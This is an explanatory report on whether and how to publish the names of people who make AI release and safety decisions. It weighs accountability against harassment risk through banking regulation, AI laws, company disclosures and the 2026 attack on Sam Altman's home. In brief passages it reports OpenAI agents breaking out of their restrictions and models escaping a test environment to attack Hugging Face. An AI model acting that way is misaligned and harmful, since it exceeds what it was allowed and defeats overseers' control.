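# Naming the people who make AI decisions, and keeping them safe

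## Accountability, and what publishing a name adds to it

A small number of people decide which artificial intelligence models reach the public and on what terms. They include directors, chief executives, the safety leads responsible for assessing or limiting the dangers of their companies' models, and the evaluators who run the tests. New rules on AI companies and considerable public pressure favour named disclosure, which means publishing which individual holds a role or took a decision. Publishing names helps outsiders hold these people to account, but it also helps anyone who wants to threaten them. In 2026, AI company staff and local officials faced harassment and violence, including an attack in San Francisco in April.

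Suppose the safety lead at a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general AI models) reads the test results on a new model and writes a memo advising delay, but loses the argument. The company releases the model a week later. Months later, a serious fault emerges, somebody leaks the memo, and reporters, customers and legislators ask who decided to release the model. The company answers that its release committee followed the agreed process.

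*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly, but its definition also applies outside the European institutions it discusses. An actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or a parliament. Consequences range from criminal penalties to a ruined public image, which Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, suffered after allegations of nepotism. Bovens held that consequences must be possible, even if nobody ever imposes any, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information.

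By that test, the company could publish every name on its release committee and still not be accountable. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability. A forum needs information, but publishing it does not oblige anyone to answer the forum's questions. A crowd that finds a name online and sends threats does not hold that person accountable either, because it imposes a consequence without hearing an explanation or reaching a judgement that anyone could contest.

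Committee decisions raise what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. For example, an evaluator might choose the tests, a manager summarise the results on a slide, the committee discuss the slide, and the chief executive sign off. Bovens listed four ways for a forum to assign responsibility. It can treat the organisation as the actor and fine the company, make the person at the top answer for everything, blame any member for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. Blaming any member is quick but hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. In the fraud affair at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it mattered greatly whether someone had ordered the secret accounts, condoned them, or was a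 statistician processing data. People who harass a junior employee over something the company did are also blaming one member for the whole.

Thompson preferred to judge individuals, and later argued that this matters as much for repair as for blame. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 2001 chose not to assign individual fault; one co-chair said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticised this choice because commissioners who wrote that "information was not shared" could not tell reformers which office had failed to share it. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance, each with a specific duty to monitor how an organisation works, so that after a failure everyone knows whom to question. An inquiry must know who these overseers are, but the public's need to know is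 less obvious, except for deterrence. One critic whom Thompson quotes complained that refusing to name names sent the wrong message to future officials, and naming people can deter those officials only if the names are public.

### What a name allows, and who needs to have it

British banking regulation holds individuals accountable, with much of the process out of public view. Since 2016 the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks, and later insurers, to give defined responsibilities to individual senior managers. Two regulators run it, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

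A name lets someone check whether its holder knows the work and whether they stand to gain from the outcome. If the safety lead's bonus depends on launching on time, a forum would want to know. The UK regulators make these checks before a senior manager starts. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that they received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and interviewed around 5% of candidates. Firms withdrew 98 applications, and the PRA had never formally rejected one. Doubtful candidates may be withdrawing before they are rejected, or the checks may rarely stop anyone. The public plays no part in these checks, but clients still lose something when a name leaves the public record. After the regime removed a tier of staff from the old register, a banker complained in Reuters Events' *Senior managers feel the heat as government changes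 accountability regime* that clients could no longer check them.

A company can hide a vacancy more easily than an unqualified holder. It can announce a safety lead and then leave the post empty for half a year. If the name is public, former colleagues and reporters notice the departure themselves. Role disclosure (publishing the post, its powers and its decisions without the holder's name) can work nearly as well if the company must also report vacancies. A regulator can add a time limit, as UK regulators do with their 12-week rule on interim cover. Without a public name, though, everyone relies on the company to report vacancies truthfully.

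A regulator or court needs the name of the person responsible so that it can question the right person. PRA supervisors increasingly write to banks asking which senior manager will deal with a particular risk, and about 70% of them said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and each firm keeps a map of how these fit together, so a firm would struggle to answer only that "the release committee" was responsible. A legislature holding a public hearing also needs somebody to appear, but that can be the chief executive rather than the person responsible for the decision, with the staff protected behind what Bovens called "the broad shoulders of the minister".

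The bodies that impose fines, dismissals and bans can hold a name privately. The PRA publishes its findings against individuals at the end of its process. But a person's reputation suffers publicly only if the public knows the name, and shareholders cannot vote against a director without knowing who the director is.

Names also make it possible to track a person's record across employers. If the same person overrode safety advice at two companies, only their identity connects the two events. UK banks must seek references covering six years of employment, partly to stop what the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* called "rolling bad apples", people with a poor record who move from one employer to the next. Firms liked the idea, but most told the FCA that the quality and timeliness of references still needed to improve. These references are private, so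 their value depends on what employers write in them. A public record avoids that weakness, but it follows a junior person around permanently.

The public therefore needs the name mainly to judge reputations and decide how to vote, and as a backstop when regulators or employers fail to investigate. That backstop matters more in AI than in banking wherever no regulator yet has the names.

### Does personal responsibility change conduct?

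All of this assumes that people behave differently when a decision has their name on it. The parliamentary commission whose 2013 report led to the UK regime believed they do. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", after finding that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

In the PRA survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms reported that the industry's behaviour had changed for the better. The PRA itself advised caution about these results because it was surveying people it regulates. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, also pointed out that the 120 or so firms made up less than a tenth of the 1,500 institutions concerned. A separate Banking Standards Board survey is somewhat better evidence because it asked employees. The share who agreed that senior leaders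 take responsibility, especially if things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That rise is modest, and there was no comparison group.

Formal sanctions were rare. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notices of disciplinary action against senior managers, for about 7,850 senior posts. The journalist Huw Jones reported that lawyers were surprised by how few penalties had followed. In one of the few cases, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, judged that the regime was fit for purpose in principle but fell short in practice.

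The PRA attributed most of any improvement in conduct to firms and individuals knowing clearly who was responsible for what. Australia has a similar regime for bank executives. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews across 15 organisations there, and found that executives felt more accountable and took more care over risk. Neither study separates the effect of a public name from the effect of a regulator knowing it, and most of the mechanisms the PRA describes operate between the firm and its supervisor.

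Ten years of practice in the UK also offer evidence about how far down the hierarchy such duties should reach. Below the senior managers, the UK regime has required firms to certify every year that staff in riskier jobs are fit for them. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) keeps individual accountability at the top but announces that this lower tier will be removed from legislation, leaving regulators free to write lighter rules. Firms had described thousands of yearly assessments and said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority of respondents disagreed, saying that the tier reinforced a culture of accountability below the top. The complaints are about paperwork, so they are weak evidence about naming people. They are consistent with an earlier survey of 60 senior bankers by the trade body UK Finance. According to a summary on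 the legal news site Mondaq, the survey found that senior managers had become more cautious, with less evidence of change among other staff.

American law took a narrower approach and required executives to sign for their companies' reports. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and elsewhere. Section 302 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company personally certify each quarterly and annual report (Zito, *SOX302 Certifications*, 2020). Just before the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission created a natural experiment. On 27 June 2002 it ordered the same two officers at 688 large firms to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that the market did not react to firms that certified or to firms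 that failed to. In a 2007 news item from Florida State University, Haslem attributed this to investors having already sorted the good companies from the bad. However, *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), a study of the same order, found that the share prices of certifying firms rose on average.

The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because share prices measure what investors learned, not whether executives prepared their accounts more carefully. The order attached a duty to executives whose names were already public. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers on the Act and reported survey evidence that it had improved financial reporting. But the Act also introduced costly internal-control reports, so nobody can credit the whole improvement to executives' signatures.

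Laboratory research helps explain why the record is so mixed. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large literature on people who expect to justify themselves, and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It helps by making people think more self-critically, which happens when they know before deciding that they will answer to an audience whose views they cannot guess, and believe that audience is well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

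Outside those conditions people become defensive. If they know what the audience wants, they drift towards it, and some return to their earlier view as soon as the audience has gone. If they have already committed themselves, they put their effort into justifying their position, which Tetlock calls post-decisional bolstering. If they see the audience as illegitimate, they may hold their position more firmly or disengage from the task. An evaluator who knows from the start that an expert inspector will go through the reasoning has a motive to look for flaws in it. If the same evaluator is named publicly after a disputed release, to a crowd that has already made its opinions clear, all the harmful conditions hold at once.

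There is less evidence from settings closer to the workplace, and it is not much more encouraging. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff of several advertising agencies, found that accountability could push them towards information their key constituencies would accept, at the expense of accuracy. Hall (2015) reviewed research linking accountability to flawed performance evaluations and wasted resources, among other things. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025), accountability had no significant positive effect on people's moral judgements. Tetlock warned Beck that simple extrapolation from the laboratory to politics is hard.

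### The role, the name, the reasons and the home

People who ask "who decided?" can mean different things. In the imagined case, the company could publish the roles, saying that the chief executive has the final say on release and that the safety lead may object in writing to the board. It could publish the reasons, meaning what the tests showed, what the safety lead feared and why the chief executive went ahead anyway. It could also publish the two names. Somebody else could publish where the two of them live and where their children go to school. This is doxxing, which means publishing private details so that others can harass or harm someone.

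The reasons matter most for judging a decision. A reader who has the memo and the reply to it can form a view on whether the release was reckless without knowing who wrote either, but could say almost nothing from the names alone. Names become important when a forum turns from the decision to the person, to ask about their competence or past record or to impose a penalty. A home address supports none of the elements in Bovens's definition, because it doesn't help anyone explain, question or judge a decision.

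Family conflicts of interest are slightly harder, since a director's spouse may own shares in a company that gains from the decision. A board or regulator can examine these conflicts in private. The company can then publish that there was a conflict and that the director stood aside, without identifying the spouse.

A published title or set of reasons can identify someone even when the name is withheld. Where a company has a single safety lead, the title identifies that person almost as well as a name would, and detailed technical reasons may point to the one specialist who could have written them. Withholding names will therefore protect people least in small teams.

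### Added exposure

How much danger a disclosure creates depends on what people know already. Added exposure is the difference: the risk a person runs after the disclosure, minus the risk that already public information creates. If r₀ is someone's chance of facing a serious threat in a given year as things stand, and r₁ is the chance once the disclosure is out, then

added exposure = r₁ − r₀

As an invented example, suppose a famous chief executive's risk is 50%, and a document naming them as the person who approved a release raises it to 50.1%. The same document names an unknown evaluator, whose risk rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. Being named adds 2 percentage points to the evaluator's risk, twenty times the 0.1 points it adds to the chief executive's, even though the chief executive is in far greater danger throughout. That danger is a reason to protect the chief executive, but withholding a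 name that everyone knows would not reduce it.

The risk a disclosure adds depends on what is disclosed and when. Publishing the chief executive's name adds almost none, while publishing their home address may add a great deal. An evaluator's name adds more risk beside the words "approved the safety tests" in the week of a scandal than in a list of forty contributors to a technical report. The company cannot withdraw the name once that week is over.

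Publishing a name usually adds more accountability for a chief executive than for an evaluator. A chief executive decides more, has a platform from which to answer, and can bear consequences in proportion to the decision. An evaluator contributes only part of a decision, and a superior or a regulator can question them about it without their name being public. The hard cases are people with real power and no public profile, such as a director who cast the deciding vote, or the safety lead in the imagined case. Publishing the safety lead's name beside the objection would give them due credit and make a later dismissal harder to pass off as routine. It would also expose them to strangers who think the objection was sabotage, and to others who think that anyone who saw the danger should have stopped the release. No general rule settles whether the benefits justify that risk, and the safety lead's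 own wishes ought to count for a good deal.

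## What AI companies and laws disclose about individuals

Even if the company in the imagined case had followed every current AI law, outsiders could not have learned who overruled the safety lead. The new laws require frontier developers to publish how they manage danger, but rarely to name the people who manage it. Most publicly known names come from company announcements, securities filings, or staff who resign and explain why.

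### What the companies choose to publish

OpenAI names the people at the top of its safety oversight. The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has the final say on whether the company releases a new model, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned that people could soon irreversibly lose control of AI, and described joining as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

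Because Christiano is named, outsiders can examine his independence. He worked at OpenAI until 2021, and he was one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board of a direct competitor. An outsider might count his time on the Trust as useful experience or as a conflict, but could not have raised the question if the two companies had published only the roles.

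Naming Kolter has been less useful. He had not commented publicly on a run of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions, and the company did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach to safety after the incidents. The public knew whom to question but had no forum, in Bovens's sense, that could make him answer. Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which a list of committee members does not provide.

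OpenAI has described decision-making roles below its board. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, an internal advisory group makes recommendations on safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The company doesn't have to announce the designation, so it can follow this procedure without outsiders learning who made a particular decision.

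Anthropic has published both the role and the name of the person who makes sure it follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. In the October 2024 version, the duties of this Responsible Scaling Officer included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and handling reports that the company had broken the policy. Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take the post. Kaplan was already prominent, so the announcement probably added little to his exposure. It also showed outsiders that a senior research executive would be enforcing limits on research.

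The Long-Term Benefit Trust is less involved in daily decisions. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of the company's directors, a share that could grow to a majority under the original design. Anthropic named the first five trustees in 2023 and has since announced directors whom the Trust appointed. Outsiders therefore learn who the trustees are and whom they choose, but little about their reasoning, which would be more useful for judging whether the Trust restrains the company.

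Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business have published less about who decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, sends decisions about dangerous capabilities to internal councils, and the company has separately named its co-founder Shane Legg as leader of one of them. Meta's framework of February 2025 leaves the judgement to "senior decision-makers". xAI, which later became part of SpaceX, wrote in its 2025 framework that it intended to designate "risk owners" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Google's councils and xAI's risk owners count as role disclosure, although stating an intention to fill a post reveals less than publishing the post's powers. Meta's wording hardly counts, since it identifies neither a post nor its powers.

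People who leave AI companies fill some of the gaps in disclosure. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI as it merged safety and research under a new vice-president. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned that autumn and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Robinson chose to be public and controlled the account. Departures are a poor substitute for regular disclosure, though, because people who leave discuss only what they want to, if they speak at all, and usually after the decisions have been made.

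### Securities filings

American securities law requires companies to name more people than any AI rule does, because investors need to know who runs a company before they buy its shares or vote for its directors. A listed company's annual proxy statement gives each director's name, age, recent career and committee seats, and the pay of its highest-paid executives. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta each file one. The company has four business days to report the departure of a director, the chief executive, the finance chief or certain other senior officers.

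These rules often don't cover the safety lead. They apply to "executive officers", broadly the people who run a principal part of the business or make policy for it, and the company has to judge whether its safety lead is one. If it decides the safety lead is not, that person can leave and the post can stay empty without any filing, even though this is the vacancy outsiders would most like to know about.

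A company selling shares to the public for the first time must also identify in its prospectus significant employees below executive rank, and the regulation gives research scientists as an example. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's restructuring in the summer of 2026 came ahead of an expected listing, so the company's lawyers will have to decide whether anybody in its safety teams counts as a significant employee. Because the test is how much a person contributes to the business, the prospectus could name a well-known researcher with no say over releases and omit an evaluator whose objections delayed one.

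Securities law also requires companies to publicly disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or one of their close relatives has a material interest, and to name the relative. The rules contain no specific exemption for a director or relative who has received threats. They do not require directors to publish their home addresses, and directors who report share dealings commonly give the company's address.

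### State laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, two of which come close to the question of who decides. They must explain how they review risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, and how they set up "internal governance practices" to ensure they carry out the rest of the framework. Both duties concern a process, so the company in the imagined case could comply by writing that its release committee reviews the assessments before every launch.

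With each new model, a large developer must also publish a report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explains how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to name the evaluators. The report must give the public a way to contact the developer, but the developer does not have to say who will reply.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The statute does not list personal safety as a ground for redaction, and a threat to one employee does not clearly count as a threat to "public safety". This omission does little harm while no provision requires developers to name individuals. It would matter if legislators required developers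 to identify whoever approved a release but left the redaction clause unchanged.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives more information than the public does. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, and large developers must send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office may show these summaries only to staff with a specific need to know. This resembles tiered disclosure, in which different audiences get different amounts of identifying detail, though the information California keeps confidential is technical. An incident report must give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it need not identify anyone responsible.

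The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended form, uses almost the same text as California's law, with the same list of subjects and grounds for redaction, but developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and from 2028 the state will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents in a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped whistleblower protections and requirements for outside audits.

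However, New York requires one filing that contains names. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement must give the names and contact details of three people whom officials can contact with questions. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. If the parent company is publicly traded, the list covers only those who own at least half. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

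The three contacts a developer lists with New York do not have to be responsible for safety or have any power over a release, so they could all be lawyers. New York's officials will know only whom to call and will have to ask who was responsible, whereas British banking supervisors already know. The penalties apply only to the company, and are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

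The redaction clause does not cover this filing, because it applies only to documents that developers publish under the law's transparency section. The clause that shields incident reports and risk assessments from public-records requests does not cover the filing either. New York's general freedom of information law has a safety exemption, which lets agencies withhold records if releasing them could endanger someone's life or safety. How well this exemption protects the contacts and owners will depend on the rules the new office writes and on whether the office checks for threats before it releases anything.

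### European rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific than either state law about who should be responsible for what. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under that chapter, signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing how the company manages the most serious risks, managing those risks directly, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is effective.

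The Code also describes an arrangement that would satisfy this duty. A board committee or an independent body oversees the system. Executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their own work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run either function. Companies can choose a different arrangement if they can justify it, but the separation gives outsiders a standard for judging a reorganisation such as OpenAI's in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that one executive in charge of both the research and safety teams would replace the head of safety. If no other executive monitors the risks, OpenAI would lack the separation that the Code describes.

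Signatories record this allocation in a framework that the EU's AI Office can read in full. The public may get only a summary, and companies can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The Code requires roles and responsibilities, so a company can comply without publishing anyone's name. The Code therefore doesn't need a personal-safety exemption, and European data protection law limits the unnecessary publication of names in any case.

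The AI Act does require a name for a different kind of product, high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must draw up a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration must include the signatory's name and function and the organisation they signed for. Providers must keep it available to national authorities for ten years. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they must also upload a copy to an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. This exception is based on what the systems do, and the Act has no similar exception for a signatory who has received threats.

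Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the AI Act lets the company choose who signs. A compliance manager could therefore sign a declaration about a product that someone more senior decided to sell. The manager's name would go into the database, while the senior person's might not. A provider can avoid this by having a director sign, since directors have real authority and their names are usually already public.

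### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and six executives from the largest American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety commitment, on 29 September 2026, and Trump published it with a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.

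Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. They monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it again. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems. None of the four layers requires a company to publish who leads the internal team or sits on the committee, so there are no names to redact for personal safety. All six signatories were already public figures, so signing added very little exposure, but it made each executive personally easier to criticise if the company falls short.

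Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The first version had no deadlines, but the White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By February, outsiders might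 therefore know that each company had a team, an auditor and a committee without knowing who the people involved were.

An auditor's identity matters more than that of most junior staff because auditors are hired for their independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but is right about these omissions. Among other changes, Desai proposes telling customers who carried out an assessment, what it covered and what it left out.

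OpenAI has shown that a company can meet much of that demand by naming organisations. Its November 2026 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's protocols for these groups cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Outsiders can look into each group's funding and ties to OpenAI without knowing which employee ran which test. This protects employees only partly, because small research groups often list their staff and name the authors on their reports.

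### OpenAI's Preparedness team in August 2026

In August 2026 reporters and OpenAI disagreed publicly over whether the company's Preparedness team, one of its main safety teams, still existed. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after some of the company's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used repository of AI tools. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

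On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team", and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget apologised for its earlier report in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and said it understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web kept its original article below OpenAI's denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

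In both accounts, specialists in each kind of risk held the responsibility, and the dispute was over whether they still made up a team. Names helped outsiders establish part of what had happened. Reporters could see that Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, was in charge for about five months and then moved to a narrower job on AI that improves itself. If OpenAI had published only the title "head of preparedness", outsiders might not have noticed the change.

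Naming Jain was also useful. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not previously identified the executive this work reported to. After the statement, journalists and legislators knew whom to ask, and anyone could look into Jain's qualifications. The statement also showed that OpenAI had a head of safety again, about five weeks after the news of Heidecke's exit. But the July reports had described a single executive over both research and safety, and the statement did not make clear whether Jain held that job or a separate one, which matters under the EU Code.

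OpenAI did not name the three research leaders or say whether Scandinaro had a successor. Outsiders also could not tell how many people still worked on Preparedness, or whether they met and reached conclusions together. Early in August, the company had slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what it called a critical threshold, but had not said who decided to do so. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Jain, Scandinaro or the Preparedness staff had caused the slowdown, or whether any of them could have insisted on it over the chief executive's objection.

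Publishing more names would have answered few of these questions. A complete staff list would have shown that people still worked on catastrophic risk, but not whether they could delay a release, and it would have exposed junior researchers during a public dispute. A short description of the team's powers, size and reporting line would have been more useful, along with the date the post of head became vacant. The Next Web argued that under the old structure people could point to a named team afterwards, whereas now the decision lay with senior staff whom OpenAI had not identified. It also gave the case for the new structure, which is that warnings can pile up unread in a central team and specialists who work beside the engineers may catch problems sooner.

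California's law offers a way to test the denial without publishing anyone's name. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if they do. An investigator could compare the spokesperson's statement with the company's internal records and interview Jain and the research leaders in private. A claim about a team's existence may or may not count as material, depending partly on what the company promises in its framework that the team will do.

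OpenAI published Jain's name at a bad time for Jain. The name went to several news outlets at once, in a rebuttal that appeared beside reports that the company was neglecting catastrophic risks. If OpenAI had named its head of safety and described the post's powers when the appointment began, outsiders would have had the same information in a calmer setting. The company did not name its research leaders, which spared them that attention. It could have protected them equally well while publishing each leader's responsibilities and giving their names to a regulator.

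The table shows who receives which information about individuals under the arrangements described above. Where an arrangement comes from a company's own policy, the company can change it without anyone else's approval.

| Disclosure item | Public | Regulator or government | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and top executives of US-listed companies | Names, careers, committee seats; pay for directors and the highest-paid executives | The same filings | Names |
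| Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Names | No additional AI-specific duty | Names |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Name and duties | No duty to name the holder | Reports of serious breaches of the policy |
| OpenAI's head of safety | Name; full powers unclear | No duty to name the holder | Reports on request, under the 2025 framework |
| OpenAI's leaders for individual risk areas | Subject areas, without names | No duty to name them | No published duty to name them |
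| Safety frameworks in California and New York | Processes | Processes | No specific duty |
| Incident reports in California and New York | Anonymised summaries in New York from 2028 | Facts of the incident; no name required | No specific duty |
| New York disclosure statement | Depends on the new office's rules and on freedom of information law | Three named contacts and the largest owners | No specific duty |
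| Responsibilities under the EU Code | A summary at most | Full framework, by role | Oversight by a committee or independent body |
| EU declaration of conformity for a high-risk system | Signatory's name and function, for most systems | The same, kept for ten years | No specific duty |
| White House accord | Names of the signatories | No duty to supply further names | Reports from the internal team and the auditor |

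## Threats and attacks against people linked to AI

No AI law had published the names of the people whom attackers singled out in the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's chief executive was already famous, an Indianapolis councillor had spoken at a public meeting, and some other people were in danger only because they were in an office building at the time. This could give some reassurance to legislators who want companies to name more people, but the man accused of the most serious attack was allegedly carrying a list that also included board members and investors, who are usually much less famous than a chief executive.

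### The attack on Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's offices

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. Three days later, an FBI agent swore in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) that there was probable cause to believe the man was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Probable cause is enough for an arrest but far less than the proof needed for a conviction. According to the complaint, Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters about 80 minutes after the fire, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

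Police also found a document that Moreno-Gama had apparently written. He seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. In the first part, headed "Your Last Warning", the writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman and wrote of advocating that others kill too. The writer then listed the names and addresses of people who were apparently AI companies' directors, chief executives and investors. The rest was an essay on the danger AI poses to humanity and a letter to Altman in case he survived.

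Officials have described the list differently. The U.S. Attorney's Office press release, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), mentions chief executives and investors but no board members, and describes the addresses as "purported" to be theirs. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) calls it "a list of targets" that the defendant had brought from Texas with a knife, a gun and ammunition. That phrase suggests he meant to go after those people himself. The federal account is also consistent with his wanting to give the list to others.

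Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The "firearm" is the incendiary device, because federal law counts destructive devices as firearms. The state charges, which include two counts of attempted murder and the attempted arson of an occupied building, carry heavier penalties of 19 years to life, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

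Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and denied that Moreno-Gama wanted to harm anyone. At a bail hearing later that month, Ward told the judge that Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for psychosis and had been seeing a psychiatrist since February. The prosecutor replied that he had "planned for weeks" to rent a car, get a gun and drive to California, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The judge, Kenneth Wine, accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. The bail ruling did not decide whether he intended to kill anyone, which the attempted murder charges require and which would be decided at trial.

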